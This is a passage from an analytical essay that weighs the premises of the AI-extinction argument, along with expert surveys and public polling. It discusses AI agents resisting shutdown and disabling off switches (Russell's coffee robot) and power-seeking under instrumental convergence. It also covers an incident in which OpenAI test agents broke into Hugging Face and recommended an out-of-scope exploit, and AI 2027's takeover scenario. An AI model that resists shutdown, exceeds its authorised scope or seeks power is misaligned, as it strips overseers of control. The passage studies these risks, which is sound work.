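The second premise can be stated without the metaphor. A system has a goal across many situations if it keeps acting to bring about the same result when its surroundings change. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems, since an agent that can keep a project going for three months is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour. Customer demand could therefore make the premise true without any machine becoming conscious.

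The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disputes this way of avoiding the question. It criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for brushing aside whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win, and argues that whether an AI system wants anything affects what it will do. As discussed at the start, behaviour can be evidence of a goal without being evidence of consciousness. But Stockfish is a poor example for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it pursues victory only through moves on the board. That can be called a goal, but such a narrow goal does not support a premise about behaviour across many situations.

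The third premise is that some of the goals will be wrong. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI system that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker calls this preposterous, and argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that it contradicts itself, because a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what its users meant. He argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting aims and interpreting requests in context.

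This objection works against the crude version of the story. Today's language models usually understand what people mean, which many early warnings expected to be hard. A model asked for paperclips will not propose harming people to make them. But a system can understand what people want without doing it. In the Hugging Face break-in, an agent interpreted its instructions correctly and still recommended continuing with an out-of-scope exploit.

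Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that such gaps occur but considers them ordinary engineering faults. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon and collect points instead of finishing the race. In Mueller's view, people who see a program do this change it. Most misalignment has ended this way so far, which is a good reason not to infer from a misbehaving system that humans will lose control of the planet. But this reasoning depends on somebody noticing the fault. A boat going in circles is easy to spot, while slightly slanted advice on a thousand investment decisions might not be. Mueller's argument is therefore partly about the third premise and partly about the fifth.

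### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will adopt some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost anything. Omohundro's examples include self-protection, acquiring resources and preserving the agent's own goals. An agent would resist having its goals changed because it could expect to make less progress on its current goals if it later pursued different ones.

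Pinker thinks the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In the 2022 exchange he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". People and chimpanzees have that drive because evolution favoured ancestors who fought for status. Nobody has bred AI systems for it, and many highly intelligent people have no wish to rule anyone.

He is right that intelligence doesn't bring such a drive with it. But as readers objected in comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, instrumental convergence doesn't depend on one. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and has a 5% chance of being switched off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the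 switch and loses no points for doing so, its expected score is 1. A robot that only maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, without resenting anybody or wanting power for its own sake.

The developers can avoid this result by subtracting 0.2 for disabling the switch. That option is then worth only 0.8, so the robot leaves the switch alone. LeCun made roughly this reply to Russell in 2019, arguing that it would be stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell worries that developers can penalise only the kinds of interference they think of. A robot that loses points for touching the switch might lock the kitchen door instead.

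Designers can also weaken a system's incentive to resist shutdown by making it unsure what its owner wants. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a robot with this uncertainty. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do something the owner dislikes, so allowing the shutdown serves its own goal better. The robot's incentive to allow shutdown shrinks as it becomes more certain about what the owner wants. Instrumental convergence is thus a tendency that depends on how people design and train a system.

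Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in 2021, proving that in a wide class of decision problems, most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might reach a fork where the left branch leads to one room and the right branch leads to three. If each room is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, it should turn right in three cases out of four, because more options lie that way. Being shut down resembles the left branch, since it closes off nearly everything the agent might do next.

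Their theorem supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. It counts all mathematically possible goals equally, whereas training selects particular ones. It also describes perfectly optimal agents, and Turner himself has warned against applying it directly to trained systems. And keeping one's options open falls far short of seizing power. An AI system that has to book a hotel might gain a little from more computing time, but it would gain nothing from taking over a power station, and trying to do so would probably get it shut down.

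The premise is therefore most convincing for a system that could expect to win a conflict with people and has an ambitious goal without a natural stopping point, such as maximising a company's profits for decades. It is much less convincing for modest tasks. Pinker's instinct that a tool has no reason to take over is sound for most tools, but relying on it would be unwise for a system told to make as much money as possible.

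### Whether people would correct them in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the fifth premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until they rebuilt their factories around them some forty years later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to be similarly slow to hand important decisions to AI, because mistakes there have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. That would give people years to find and fix faults.

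They also think that people can control an AI system without understanding everything it does internally. Engineers keep dangerous machinery safe by limiting what each part can reach, monitoring the machinery and installing devices that shut it off when something goes wrong. The same methods can apply to a very capable AI system, and other AI systems can help with the monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one.

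The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of this. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into the other company, and nobody had adopted them for anything important. Slow adoption protects people from a system they can choose not to use, but not from one that gets out of a developer's test environment. A system might also do small jobs well because those are the ones people check, and then it would have no failures there to expose it.

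The incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because ordinary precautions might have prevented it. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes recent incidents to lapses in oversight and engineering that companies can address with known security practices, such as properly closed test environments and continuous monitoring. The Los Angeles Times likewise argues that the people in charge encouraged the agents' behaviour and did not pay enough attention.

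Both newspapers offer this as reassurance, but the fifth premise is about people. If one of the world's leading AI companies failed to apply a well-known remedy, that is some evidence for the premise. That evidence would be weaker, and the sceptics' case stronger, if this proved to be a single lapse followed by better security rather than one of a series.

According to IT之家, Pinker also concedes that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, and he finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. These remedies are sensible, but they protect people only if companies adopt them, and he admits that he misjudged how careful the companies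 would be.

A different objection is that small disasters would come before large ones and give people time to react. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert who used to worry about extinction, defends this view in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, hosted by Liron Shapira. Korman expects harmful security failures to give people repeated chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop the development of superintelligence. Shapira answers that he can't see anybody at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman replies that someone outside the company could intervene, if necessary with a drone strike on the data centre.

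Learning from accidents has worked well in aviation because investigators can find the wreckage, work out the cause and ground the aircraft. These conditions might not hold for AI. An AI system that concealed its aims would produce fewer visible accidents, and training could remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. Shutting a system down also becomes harder as people come to depend on it. In 2026 OpenAI could pause its agents and lose only some work. If a country's hospitals and payment systems ran on one company's AI, switching it off could kill people, and officials would hesitate even if they had doubts about the AI.

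*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments by two writers who reject most of them, objects that nobody knows how fast AI would advance near the critical point. If the advance took a decade, people could learn from several accidents, but if it took a month they might not learn from any. This is a fair objection to relying on accidents, though it isn't evidence that the advance will take a month. Korman tells Shapira that believers have to show why people would watch things get steadily worse and be unable to reverse them, and gradual dependence on AI doesn't answer this unless they can also say why nobody would keep a backup.

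### From loss of control to extinction

In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how an AI system could kill everyone. They found that nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate would each be much harder to turn into extinction than people tend to assume. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 people alive. The existing nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone either. The researchers worried more about deliberate climate change, because some industrial gases trap heat so strongly that enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable.

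According to Vermeer and colleagues, an AI system would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping without being found out, and keep itself running after the people who maintained it were dead. They concluded that causing extinction would be extremely difficult, but that they could not rule it out.

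*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others in 2025, describes how an AI system could overcome some of these obstacles. In its bleaker ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. It can do this and still maintain itself only because people have already allowed it to build its own industrial economy. The obstacles that RAND describes are greatest for an AI system that still depends on human electricians, and they would weaken as robots took over such work.

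Pinker makes fun of the timing, since the end of 2026 was only weeks away and the scenario gave 2027 as the most likely year. This is a little unfair, because 2027 was the most likely date for the decisive advance in AI, and the killing comes three years later in the story.

RAND's first condition may also be too strict, because a system could cause extinction without having it as an objective. People have wiped out many species this way by clearing land for farms. However, most of those species lived only in a small area, and people live across the world. People could also lose control and survive. Bargaining with people or ignoring them might take an AI system less effort than fighting them, and a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

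Vermeer has more recently criticised the forecasts themselves. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that estimates of extinction risk are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. That is a good reason not to take precise figures too seriously, but it applies to very low figures as well. Jerry Kaplan, a technologist who teaches at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would put the risk alongside aliens landing tomorrow. His comparison leaves out the billions of dollars that people are spending to develop AI.

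### Multiplying the premises

A common objection to the whole argument is that it has too many steps. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a critic who says that failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. This doesn't answer the objection, because other kinds of harm don't make a long chain of conditions more likely to hold.

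A better way to assess the objection is to assign each step a probability. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the fifth row treats "may fail" as "do fail".

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems plan better than people | 50% | 95% |
| They pursue goals across many situations | 40% | 90% |
| Some important goals are unintended | 30% | 80% |
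| They seek resources and resist interference | 30% | 90% |
| People fail to correct them in time | 10% | 50% |
| **Loss of control** | **0.18%** | **31%** |
| Loss of control leads to extinction | 5% | 50% |
| **Extinction** | **0.009%** | **15%** |

The low column gives a risk of extinction of about 1 in 11,000, and the high column gives about 1 in 6. The columns differ by no more than a factor of ten in any row, but their results differ by a factor of about 1,700. Two people can therefore disagree moderately about every step and reach conclusions so far apart that each thinks the other is irrational.

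In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six premises much like these to estimate a chance of about 5% that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to over 10%. The reviewers of his report gave figures from far below 1% to above 70%. Pinker notes that Alexander's estimates of the risk of extinction lie between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the exchange, quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that they are not measurements, but writing them down at least shows which step of the argument each judgment is about.

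The result also depends on how much the truth of one premise makes the others more likely. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises a 50% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 50%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some of the same facts affect several premises. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are by nature hard to control, and that each premise has a 90% chance of being true if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. Each premise taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all five are true is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. That is almost ten times the figure for independent premises.

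People who multiply low probabilities for each premise often ask how likely each one seems today, when they should ask how likely it would be if the earlier premises had come true. For instance, if capable AI systems had unintended goals and were resisting interference, people would presumably already be finding them hard to correct.

But some correlations lower the risk. Better planning might come with a better grasp of what people want, and a system that openly resisted its operators would alarm governments into acting. Believers also tend to make their own mistake of finding a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Each detail that makes *AI 2027* vivid, such as the solar panels on the icecaps or the dozen pathogens, makes that exact sequence of events less likely.

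### Where the disagreement lies

Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. They are also closer on the first premise than their tone suggests, now that Pinker has admitted underestimating language models. LeCun disputes the method and the date. Kaplan, among the least worried of the critics, has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, so people can evidently accept the first premise without being very worried. The second premise depends largely on what companies choose to build, and they are trying to build agents that work on their own for longer. The fourth is plausible for ambitious goals but weak for modest ones, so it adds little risk unless the third is true.

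The disagreement about losing control is therefore mainly about whether training will leave very capable AI systems with ambitious goals that nobody intended (the third premise) and whether people will find and correct those goals in time (the fifth). The disagreement about extinction is also about the final step. Mueller, Korman, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect faults to show up while they are still small enough to fix, which makes the fifth premise unlikely even if the third is true. Alexander and MIRI fear that an AI system could do well at every small job and still have the wrong goals when somebody gives it a large one.

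## What AI experts believe and why they disagree

Many AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm but still see a real chance of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports results from the 2023 round of the largest survey of these researchers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Such surveys show how common the worry is among people who understand the technology, but they are much less useful for judging whether the worried or the unworried researchers have better reasons.

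### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts published the survey's fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face break-in. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, which fits Alexander's "over half", and 26% gave at least 25%.

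The median had been 5% a year earlier. The doubling may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from about 16% to 18%.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question but 10% for a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are evidently too rough for fine comparisons. AI Impacts told critics in an *FAQ* that four different questions about outcomes like extinction had all produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is good evidence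 that the typical respondent sees a risk of at least several percent.

The forecasts of timing are even rougher. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. When respondents were asked about machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

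Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about one in ten of the people invited to the latest round replied, so refusals like his could skew the sample. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the 2023 results in a journal, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but comparing response rates between groups can't detect people who declined because of what they thought of the questions.

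By contrast, the British survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, found that 3% of researchers were concerned about existential risk, though more worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The two results are compatible, because someone who worries mainly about surveillance and bias may still answer "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction.

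### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Respondents therefore tended to accept or reject the premises about goals and correction together. Some may have assessed each premise separately and reached the same verdict on both, but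 others may have based their answers on a general picture of AI.

The clusters are correlations between answers, so they don't show that the field has split into two camps. On most of the disputed statements, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale, so many researchers probably agree in part with both views.

Field also reports that 78% agreed with the mild statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% said such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A researcher could consistently think that the risk is 1%, that newspapers exaggerate it and that specialists should work on it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, up from 47% in 2016. However, the survey's definition of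 safety included making AI systems more robust and trustworthy, which few people would oppose.

### Whether ignorance explains the doubt

Krueger's charge that AI researchers reject arguments they don't know is partly testable with Field's data. Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Another term, "scalable oversight", means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those less familiar with it, 41% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it.

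Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the first few papers weak may stop reading. Similarly, people who know what a "trine" is in astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in horoscopes, but this doesn't show that astronomers doubt astrology because they haven't studied it enough.

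The make-up of the sample may also explain part of the correlation. It included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that also funded the study. They know the terms from their work, and they were far more worried than everyone else. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, although most barely knew the name for the argument that predicts this.

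A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that a few pages of argument won't win over most sceptics.

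### Forecasters who argued and did not agree

People who argued for months didn't come to agree either. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, held a tournament in which specialists debated "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

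The experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' figures were 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Participants could win money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

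The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed, an exercise known as an adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. These figures don't represent expert opinion, because the organisers chose people for their disagreement.

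Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about how soon AI would do severe harm and how bad the harm would be. Views on AI's future capability were not the main cause, since both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important intellectual work by 2100. Their estimates were also closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including severe unhappiness and large falls in population. The sceptics then gave a 30% chance of such harm, and the concerned group gave 40%.

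Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, about 20 percentage points, by roughly one point. The rest of the disagreement seemed to depend on general outlook. The sceptics expected gradual change and wanted strong evidence for extreme claims, while the concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous in itself. Because these differences are so deep, new incidents may change expert opinion less than either side expects.

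Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress. These errors are a reason to raise low risk estimates that assume slow progress. But a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics competitions could still be right about how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system.

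That panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), makes regular forecasts that researchers can check later. Most of these forecasts are far more modest than what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%, and its median superforecaster put it at 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

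The experts and superforecasters were closer than in 2022, when their figures for the same kind of catastrophe were 12% and 2.1%. The expert median may have fallen because the Forecasting Research Institute asked different experts, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists economists and policy researchers among the new panel's members. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that either side persuaded the other.

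The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports panel members' separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and the median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work, and the median estimate was 10%. Disagreement about speed can therefore explain a fivefold difference between two people's estimates, but not a 170-fold difference.

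The panel finished its forecasts a month before the Hugging Face break-in. In October the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about self-improving AI, and 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, adds that most respondents saw the greatest dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society. The survey had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether the summer's incidents changed the researchers' minds.

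### Who counts as an expert

Survey results depend on how the experts are chosen. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* draws on 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. A commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are unlikely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and stay away from such summits.

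*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, has a milder form of the same problem. It counts people as experts if they have worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works on it, and people rarely spend years on a risk they consider imaginary. Only nine of the 272 experts worked at leading AI companies.

Surveys of people who build AI also select for certain beliefs. People who think AI research will end in disaster may avoid or leave the field, and those who think it will achieve nothing have little reason to join. AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

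Emily Bender's complaint that the news relies too much on industry insiders applies to some steps of the argument more than to others. People who train models are well placed to judge whether training leaves models with unintended goals, but a security engineer may know more about whether a company would notice and contain a misbehaving system. Biologists are the obvious people to ask whether an AI system could kill everyone with a virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that an attempt to make such a virus would more likely fail than succeed, because every piece has to come together in the right order.

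An AI developer's estimate of extinction risk combines expert judgement about some steps with educated guesses about others. Superforecasters have shown skill on questions that are settled within months or a few years, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

### What a p(doom) can convey

Nobody can calculate a p(doom) from past cases, the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. Field cites estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by LeCun. People also use the term for different outcomes, and survey answers depend heavily on the outcome named in the question.

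| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

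The last two rows come from the same survey panel. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about the smaller disaster, at 70%, so they are not always less worried about AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 risk experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. Because $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the panel's forecasts.

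Reports can easily misstate the period an estimate covers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", although the article itself gave the right period. A p(doom) also usually doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and the same number may cover either or both.

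Even two people who give a 10% chance of the same disaster by the same date can have different reasons. One may think the chance is 10% however fast AI advances. The other may think there is a 50% chance of rapid progress, with a 20% chance of disaster if progress is rapid and almost none otherwise. The second person has a much stronger reason than the first to support a slowdown.

A percentage can also be a forecast of what share of experts will hold a view, rather than the chance of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average forecast was 23%, which the institute at first presented as if experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panel could be certain that 23% of its members would describe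 progress as rapid without giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

Experts who agree on a number may not have reached it independently. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put AI Impacts' question to hundreds of language models without web access and analysed answers from 241 of them. The typical answer was about 10%, the same as the human median in 2024. The models had learned from text written by people, so they were probably repeating a common estimate, as a researcher may do after often hearing colleagues say 10%.

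A probability is still more useful for making decisions than a phrase such as "a serious risk". The superforecasters put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is an expected 830,000 deaths or more, enough to justify independent testing of AI systems even if the concerned experts greatly overestimate the risk. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would have much larger downsides than testing, including any delay to medical advances, so the case for a ban depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

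## How the public comes to believe or doubt the warning

Most people outside AI research have never estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, so pollsters ask vaguer questions, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2026 nearly three quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. About a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

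### From "concerned" to "most important"

The polling firm YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2023, 46% of 20,810 US adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for the same question in late 2024.

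Later polls worded the question differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easier to agree with because many things could potentially threaten human survival. Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked how great the risk was, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

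| Question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 1,110 US adults, late 2024 | 36% |
| Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
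| AI is one of the two most important issues | The same voters | 6% |

People can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. A parent can be very concerned about a disease that strikes one child in 50,000, and someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction can sensibly be very concerned too. "Moderate risk" is just as hard to interpret as "very concerned", since it may mean 2% to one person and 30% to another.

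The dates and samples also differ, so wording doesn't explain all of the spread. The last two rows are the most informative because they come from the same people. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI there. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

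Believing that AI will probably kill everyone therefore did almost nothing to make AI a political priority for these voters. Some may have thought politicians could do nothing about it, and others may have said "likely" without thinking through what it would mean. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

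The AI dangers that people rank highly are more familiar ones. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time, based on data from the spring. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

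People worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they were more worried about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same order in another September poll, though most respondents also worried about AI acting on its own. The share of people who say they fear AI will destroy humanity therefore probably includes many who are thinking of terrorists or governments, and it overstates how many accept the argument about losing control of AI.

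### Before and after the incidents

Only a question asked in the same words before and after the summer of 2026 can show whether the break-in and the resignations changed people's minds. Quinnipiac asked one such question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and in late September 53% did. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there was no measurable change in this opinion over the summer.

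*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides a useful baseline because it reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. The share of adults expecting AI to have a bad effect on the country over ten years barely moved, from 42% to 39%, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion about AI can evidently shift within four months when people see something being built near their homes. The second round ended on 19 July, before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and included no question about extinction.

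Fear of extinction has probably risen, but it is hard to say when. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, compares that month with 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The two polls are three years apart, and the figure of 36% for late 2024 suggests that concern fell before it rose. The incidents may have caused much of the increase, or the increase may have begun before them. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question did not name AI.

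People outside the United States share the worry. Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. These polls took place from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, so they may have measured a temporary peak in concern.

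### Films, headlines and chatbots

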